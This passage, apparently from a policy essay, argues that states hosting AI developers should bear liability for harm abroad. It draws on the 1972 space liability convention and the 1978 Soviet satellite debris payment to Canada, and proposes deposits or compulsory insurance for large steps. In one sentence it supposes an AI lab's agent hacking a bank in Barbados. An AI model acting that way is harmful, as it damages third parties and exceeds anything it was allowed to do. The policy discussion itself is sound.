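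Liability would give the host state a reason to consider harm abroad even if foreigners had no vote. At Bridgetown, Mottley said that an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados. Space law goes further by making the state itself liable. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches an object must pay for damage the object does on the ground, even if no one was careless. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million, about half of what Canada had claimed.

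If the host state in the opening example had to pay for all the harm abroad, its expected cost would rise from $50 billion to $200 billion, and it would refuse the step out of self-interest. But no government could pay $100 trillion after a disaster, and it would know this when it decided. Liability would therefore work best for harms on the scale of the Medicare breach or a hacked bank. For larger harms, other states could ask for money in advance, such as a deposit or compulsory insurance for each large step. An insurer would then have its own reason to examine the developer's safeguards, although it would have no accident record to base its price on.
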